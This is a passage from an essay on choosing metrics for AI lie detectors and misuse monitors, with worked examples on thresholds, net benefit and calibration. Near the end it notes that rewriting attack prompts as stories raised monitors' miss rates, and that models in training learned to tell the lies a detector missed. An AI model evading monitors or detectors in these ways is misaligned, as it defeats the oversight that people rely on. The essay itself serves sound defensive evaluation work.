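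Even a few labelling errors can distort results at a strict false positive rate (FPR). Suppose 1,000 replies are labelled "honest", but ten of them, or 1%, are lies. A good detector will flag many of those ten, and each will count as a false alarm. Detector Y catches 70% of lies at a true FPR of 1%, so it flags about seven of the mislabelled lies and about ten honest replies, which makes the measured FPR 1.7%. To bring that down to 1%, the team has to raise the threshold, and Y then catches only 41% of lies.

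| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR, correct labels | 20% | 70% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, 1% mislabelled | 17% | 41% |
| AUROC, correct labels | 0.906 | 0.856 |
| AUROC, 1% mislabelled | 0.902 | 0.852 |

The errors halve Y's lead at the strict threshold but barely change either AUROC. The effect is much larger at a measured FPR of 0.1%. There, a detector that ranks every lie above every honest reply could flag only one of the ten mislabelled lies, so it would appear to catch about 18% of lies instead of all of them.

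An error rate of 1% is realistic for a carefully built dataset. *Telling FIBS* estimated a rate of 0.74% for its deception data, with an interval of 0.57% to 0.99%, using a strong language model's verdicts as the reference. Other lie-detection data may be much worse; about a quarter of one set of labels changed on a second check.

When there are only ten or so false alarms, a team can read them all. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a sample of eight false alarms, one of which was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. That request was labeled "benign", but the detector was right to flag it. Correcting only one detector's false alarms would favor that detector, so reviewers should check the flags from every system, along with a sample of unflagged replies, without knowing which system flagged what.

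Random label errors shrink the gaps between systems but keep their order in a large enough sample, while errors that follow a pattern can change the order. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a test for whether models see objects that aren't there, and some of the best models by F1 dropped to the bottom. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrections to a set of difficult images changed accuracy more than rankings, and the rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.90.

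The labeling rule can also fail completely. Mittal and Mittal ran the same four detectors on a second set of questions, where an automatic rule marked about 60% of the models' answers as correct, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. The detectors' AUROCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal attribute the drop to the labels, since the detectors had done much better on the trivia questions.

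Sometimes people dispute which label is right. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts' and crowdworkers' choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Even when each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Switching groups didn't change the ranking of six chatbots, but Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that it would change at least one position among ten chatbots over the same range of quality. More labels from the same group can't settle such a ranking. An evaluator has to decide whose judgment matters, or report both groups' results.

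### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

If two systems are equally good and a researcher tries five unrelated metrics, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level. Real metrics are often correlated, which usually lowers the chance, but researchers also have many more than five to choose from, and trying more raises it.

The rule for marking answers right or wrong gives a researcher similar freedom. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked whichever rule most favored each method of estimating a model's uncertainty. Perplexity, a standard method, then ranked in the top three in 44.4% of comparisons, up from 12.5%. Even answer length, a crude stand-in for uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%.

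Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show how naming a metric in advance limits researchers' freedom to choose one after seeing the results. They sent a language-model judge the same 100 requests on two days, each asking it to rank ten candidates. The full ranking was identical on both days for 78% of requests, the top choice was the same for 95%, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept the same order. Someone who chose the metric afterwards could have reported only the pair order and called the judge almost perfectly stable. But Zhu and Zhang had committed to requiring identical full rankings for at least 99% of requests, so they reported a failure.

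Their plan did not guarantee a sensible test, because they set the 99% minimum without first measuring how much the judge varied. They later found that repeats on the same day agreed only about 80% of the time, so no judge of this kind could have passed. A pilot costing about three yuan revealed the problem, but only after they had made almost 53,000 requests. Requiring full agreement would also be needlessly strict for a user who needs only the top choice.

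Naming the metric also leaves other choices open. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many, including the model version, the prompt wording, and whether to retry or exclude refusals. When a comparison stops can also matter. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one training method led on validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached a maximum reward about 67% higher over the full budget of 100 steps. The guide recommends fixing the metric and the budget in advance and reporting every metric for every method.

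A reversal that a team notices only after seeing the results may still be real. To find out, the team can write down both metrics and the ranking it expects under each, then test the systems on new examples.

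## Which metric fits which decision?

Suppose a team must choose between lie detectors X and Y, whose AUROCs are 0.906 and 0.856. Flores and colleagues suggest asking two questions before choosing a metric. The first is whether the team decides about each reply separately or can review only a fixed number of replies. The second is whether it already knows how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm or, if reviews are limited, how many it can do.

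| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio or budget known | Net benefit (accuracy, if both errors are equally bad) | Precision or recall among the cases reviewed |
| Cost ratio or budget uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |

The left column follows from the earlier result that these metrics are averages of regret. A team needs only the regret at its own cost ratio if it knows that ratio, and an average over several ratios if it doesn't.

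In the right column, the best detector is the one that finds the most lies, whatever the cost ratio. If the team reviews K replies and finds TP of the P lies, it wastes K − TP reviews and misses P − TP lies. K and P are the same for every detector, so finding more lies reduces both numbers. For the company with 100 lies in 100,000 replies, we again join the measured points on each ROC curve with straight lines. With 1,000 reviews, Y finds about 65 lies and X about 20. With 10,000 reviews, X finds about 89 and Y about 75. AUROC, as explained earlier, averages over all possible budgets.

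Flores and colleagues think most real decisions belong in the bottom left cell, but they found in a survey of conference papers that researchers rarely use the metrics in that cell. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% of the papers with yes-or-no classifiers reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy.

The survey is better evidence of what researchers report than of what decisions they face. A language model read the papers, and people checked only a handful of its answers. A second model classified the large majority of the decisions as separate ones, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because the question required more complex reasoning. Fixed budgets may well be more common in AI oversight, where people can read only a limited number of transcripts.

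### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / n.

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold, the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this weighting to the exchange rate a wine importer must apply before subtracting costs in euros from income in dollars.

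At a threshold of 10%, the ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues tested on 894 women had 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.443. The natural alternative is to give every woman the advanced surgery, which would treat all 434 cancers and 460 benign tumours, for a net benefit of (434 − 460/9)/894 = 0.428. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers. A hospital could not have worked this out from the model's AUROC of 0.91 or its F1 of 0.82.

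Decision curve analysis calculates net benefit at every reasonable threshold and plots it alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and on no one. For the tumour model, clinicians from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40%, and the model beat both defaults throughout. A model whose curve is highest over the whole reasonable range is the clear choice, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives.

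Vickers and colleagues also argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the higher net benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Their example is a person rushing home who can take either of two buses, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. This seems right when the choice can't wait and both options are equally easy to use, but it doesn't justify publishing the difference as a finding about the buses.

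### Limiting the Brier score to plausible costs

Advocates of decision curves have criticized the Brier score. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) considers a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does little harm, while leaving the cancer there lets it return. The paper compares a sensitive test, which catches 95% of the cases but wrongly flags 50% of the other patients, with a specific test, which catches 50% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients.

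| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold (higher is better) | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Brier score limited to costs of 5% to 20% (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

For a test that gives only a yes-or-no result, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers. The sensitive test gives more wrong answers because most patients have no spread, so it has a worse Brier score than the specific test. At a threshold of 5%, however, a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, and the sensitive test is clearly better.

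Assel and colleagues blame the Brier score's dependence on the base rate. Flores and colleagues interpret the criticism as being about which cost ratios the score includes. The ordinary Brier score averages regret over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, including ones that no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues instead average over only the plausible ones, which produced the last row of the table.

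For a range of 5% to 20%, we raise every forecast below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every forecast above 0.20 to 0.20. We then calculate the Brier score, subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get under the same limits, and divide the difference by the width of the range, 0.15. A missed case adds (0.95² − 0.80²)/0.15 = 1.75 and a false alarm adds (0.20² − 0.05²)/0.15 = 0.25, so a miss counts seven times as much. The specific test misses 10% of all patients and wrongly flags 4%, scoring 0.10 × 1.75 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.185. The sensitive test misses 1% and wrongly flags 40%, scoring 0.1175.

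The limited score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all forecasts below 5% alike. That is harmless if nobody would act differently on a forecast of 1% than on one of 4%. Log loss also has a limited version, which gives more weight to the lower end of a range like this one.

Limiting the range of thresholds can change which model scores best on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose predicted risk of breast cancer is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues adapted one XGBoost model to a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary log loss was 0.193, much worse than the 0.155 or 0.156 of the three models compared earlier. When log loss was limited to the range doctors use, the adapted model scored 0.0123 and the others scored 0.0153. Someone choosing by ordinary log loss would therefore have rejected the best model for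 this decision.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Assel and colleagues use the Brier score early in model development, and object only to using it to decide what doctors should adopt. Net benefit suits a team that knows its threshold. If the team knows the threshold only roughly, a limited-range score is more suitable.

### What detectors X and Y would cost

For the company with 100 lies in 100,000 replies, let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed lie cost M, the amount that catching the lie would have saved after paying for the review. The company can use no detector, use X or Y at either of the measured thresholds, or review everything. We can rule out X at a 1% FPR, because Y catches more lies with as many false alarms, and Y at a 10% FPR, because X catches more there. The total costs of the other options are as follows.

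| | Formula | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100M | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Y at 1% FPR | 30M + 999 | 1,299 | 3,999 | 30,999 | 300,999 |
| X at 10% FPR | 10M + 9,990 | 10,090 | 10,990 | 19,990 | 109,990 |
| Review everything | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

Each option is cheapest in one column. To find where the best choice changes, divide the extra false alarms by the extra lies caught:

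- From no detector to Y: 999/70 = 14.
- From Y to X: (9,990 − 999)/(90 − 70) = 450.
- From X to reviewing everything: (99,900 − 9,990)/(100 − 90) = 8,991.

The company should therefore use neither detector if a missed lie is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, detector Y if it is 14 to 450 times as bad, and detector X if it is 450 to about 9,000 times as bad. If a missed lie is even worse than that, the company should review everything.

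Net benefit gives the same answer in a form that is easier to read. At M = 100, Y has a net benefit of 70 − 999/100 ≈ 60, equivalent to catching 60 lies with no false positives. X at a 10% FPR has a net benefit of 90 − 9,990/100 ≈ −10, so using X at this threshold and value of M is worse than using no detector, even though X has the higher AUROC.

### Metrics for six alignment decisions

Most alignment decisions fit one of the four cells, but a few depend on something the cells don't cover, such as how a model will respond to training.

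| Decision | Metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging live traffic | TPR at an affordable FPR, counted per session or task; net benefit if the costs are known | Nearly all traffic is harmless, so false alarms dominate the cost |
| Spending a fixed number of human reviews | Share of real cases found within the budget | The reviews cost the same whatever they find |
| Choosing a training signal | For a lie detector, TPR on the trained model's own replies; for a reward model, accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own answers | Training seeks out missed errors, and correct rankings alone can teach slowly |
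| Deciding on release | Chance of at least one success for misuse, chance of succeeding every time for unattended agents, with upper confidence limits | The danger depends on how many failures the user can afford |
| Supporting a probability claim in a safety argument | Log loss or a limited-range score, plus calibration near the claimed probability | The argument relies on the number itself, so good ranking isn't enough |
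| Comparing methods in research | AUROC, plus Brier score or log loss if the outputs are probabilities | Future users' thresholds and costs are unknown |

A team monitoring live traffic first has to decide what counts as one false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds per session, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

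*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on harmless traffic alone, which fixes the FPR regardless of how common misuse is. F1 changes with the rate of misuse, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real traffic. If the scores are too coarse, setting the threshold this way can fail to reach a low target FPR. Suppose a language model rates sessions from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of the harmless ones a 10. Any threshold that flags anything will then have an FPR of at least 3%.

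A threshold can also come with a guarantee, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one kind that limits a risk on average and another that limits it with high probability. A team that sets its threshold only once should prefer the second, because the average risk can stay within the limit even if an unlucky calibration sample puts that team's own risk above it. For 95% confidence in a 5% false alarm limit, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks.

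The same paper shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for a 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of them in the test. Another setting had an AUROC of 0.87 but only 23 harmless calibration tasks, too few to set any threshold. The paper therefore treats AUROC as suitable evidence that a model's activations contain useful information, but not that an alarm based on them works. None of its four settings supported the claim that such an alarm works.

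A limit on the FPR is a shortcut for judging how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a tolerable error rate in advance, because the right limit depends on the base rate. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a 1% limit suits the company with 100 lies among its 100,000 replies. If 10,000 of the replies were lies, using Y at a 1% FPR would be as bad as 300,900 false alarms, while reviewing everything would be only as bad as 90,000. The shortcut is reasonable when misuse is known to be rare.

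A safety argument needs a separate check of calibration. Suppose 5% of a model's denials are lies, and a detector gives every denial a 1% chance of being a lie. Its expected Brier score is 0.0491, compared with 0.0475 if it had correctly assigned 5%. The detector understates the risk fivefold, but its Brier score is only 3% worse. Its log loss is 21% worse, at 0.240 instead of 0.199. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that a low Brier score doesn't show good calibration, and recommends checking calibration separately. To test a claim that the risk is below 5%, an evaluator can collect the cases in which the detector gave a probability below 5% and count how many were lies.

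### When nobody can state the cost

Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody can act on a prediction without judging how bad each kind of error would be. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk and nobody knows whether that is high or low, the model can't help with the decision. People often resist making this judgment about missed lies, but a team that flags replies at any threshold has already made it, at least implicitly, by accepting some number of missed lies to avoid false alarms.

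The value of catching a lie relative to avoiding a false alarm can also be a rough estimate. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from risks at which the decision is obvious, such as 2% and 98%, and moving inward until the doctor is no longer sure. For detectors X and Y, the upper end of the range in which Y is best is more than thirty times the lower end. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each false alarm, Y is the right choice when catching a lie is worth between about 70 minutes and 37 hours of the reviewer's time. Many teams could judge whether their own value falls in that range without agreeing on an exact figure.

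At least one AI developer has published the weights it gave to different kinds of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. They wanted almost no flags on ordinary prompts but could accept occasional ones on security questions.

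These weights apply to error rates, so the weight of a single missed attack depends on how common attacks are. One more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten more points of missed attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, and those increases amount to about 10,000 false alarms and 10 missed attacks. A missed attack then counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If only one prompt in a million is an attack, the same weights make a missed attack count as much as 100,000 false alarms. Anyone who sets weights this way should convert them to counts and check that the ratio still seems right.

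Net benefit is least convincing for catastrophes. It adds up the harm from separate mistakes and counts every miss as equally bad, so ten misses are ten times as bad as one. One missed act of sabotage could matter more than thousands of missed lies about trivia, and reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a million about how many false alarms would be equally bad. For X and Y, though, everyone who thinks a miss is worse than 9,000 false alarms will conclude that neither detector is good enough to replace reviewing everything. If reviewing everything is impossible, the company has to limit what the model can do.

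### When nobody knows the base rate

The prices at which the company should switch detectors depend on how many lies there are.

| Lies in 100,000 replies | Use neither | Use Y at 1% FPR | Use X at 10% FPR | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | M below 143 | 143 to 4,500 | 4,500 to 90,000 | above 90,000 |
| 100 | M below 14 | 14 to 450 | 450 to 9,000 | above 9,000 |
| 1,000 | M below 1.4 | 1.4 to 45 | 45 to 890 | above 890 |

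If a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best choice is neither detector in the first row, Y in the second and X in the third. Making lies ten times as common has almost the same effect as making each missed lie ten times as bad, so a team should put as much effort into estimating the base rate as into agreeing on how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm. Reading random replies helps to estimate the base rate, but a team would have to read about 3,000 without finding a lie to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

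A detector's probabilities also need adjusting when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector calibrated on a balanced benchmark gives a reply a 90% chance of being a lie, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one reply in 1,000 is a lie in practice, the odds become 9 × 1/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) builds this adjustment into a version of log loss and averages it over a plausible range of base rates, much as the limited-range scores average over costs.

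The adjustment assumes that lies become rarer but otherwise stay the same. A similar assumption is plausible for a disease that is less common in one city than in another, but less so for an AI model after safety training, which might remove the obvious lies and leave the subtle ones. The TPR would then fall along with the base rate, and measuring its drop would require a test on new lies.

### When people or models adapt to the measure

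A metric measures a detector's performance on a fixed set of cases, but attackers and models in training can change the cases. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, their selected probe and a monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, so no metric calculated from that miss rate could have separated them. When another model rewrote such attacks as stories to disguise them, the Gemini monitor missed 21% and the probe missed 42%.

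Training can have a similar effect without any attacker, as in the experiments where models learned to tell the lies that a detector missed. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that honest probabilities score best on the cases in the test.

A team can use a pessimistic TPR when weighing missed lies against false alarms. If people learn to evade Y and its TPR at a 1% FPR falls from 70% to 35%, Y is worth using only if a missed lie is more than 999/35 ≈ 29 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 14. If X still caught 90% of lies at a 10% FPR, it would become the better choice at a ratio of 8,991/55 ≈ 163, down from 450. A better estimate of the TPR comes from attacks designed against the detector, or from the model's replies after training, with some test cases withheld from the developers.

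### One number or the whole curve?

Managers and regulators often want one number, and sometimes need one to rank a long list of options. A skill score, the share of a base-rate forecast's error that a model removes, is easier to read than a raw Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues show that the same rescaling works for limited-range scores, so a limited-range skill score is a good candidate when the costs are roughly known.

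A single combined score fixes how much each type of error counts, and readers may want to weight the errors differently. Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates into one weighted test error, which was lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) than for their selected probe (2.64%). They also publish all nine rates, so a reader most concerned about jailbreaks already in circulation can see that the probe missed 2.4% of them while Gemini missed 8.7%, and might reasonably prefer the probe.

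For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. They think ROC curves add little, partly because it is hard to see the thresholds on them. They also published the predicted risk and the outcome for each of the 894 women in their example. With data like these, anyone can calculate net benefit at their own threshold, or a metric invented after the study came out.

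AI researchers could do the same with little effort, since the file needs only a score, a label and a session number for each reply, without the text. The session numbers let readers count false alarms per session as well as per message. If the replies are sensitive, sharing this file is also much safer than releasing transcripts, though readers then can't check the labels.

Publishing everything also makes it easier to pick a favorable metric afterwards. X's developer could quote its AUROC and leave out its false alarms. This is another reason to name the main metric, the decision and the range of costs before the test.
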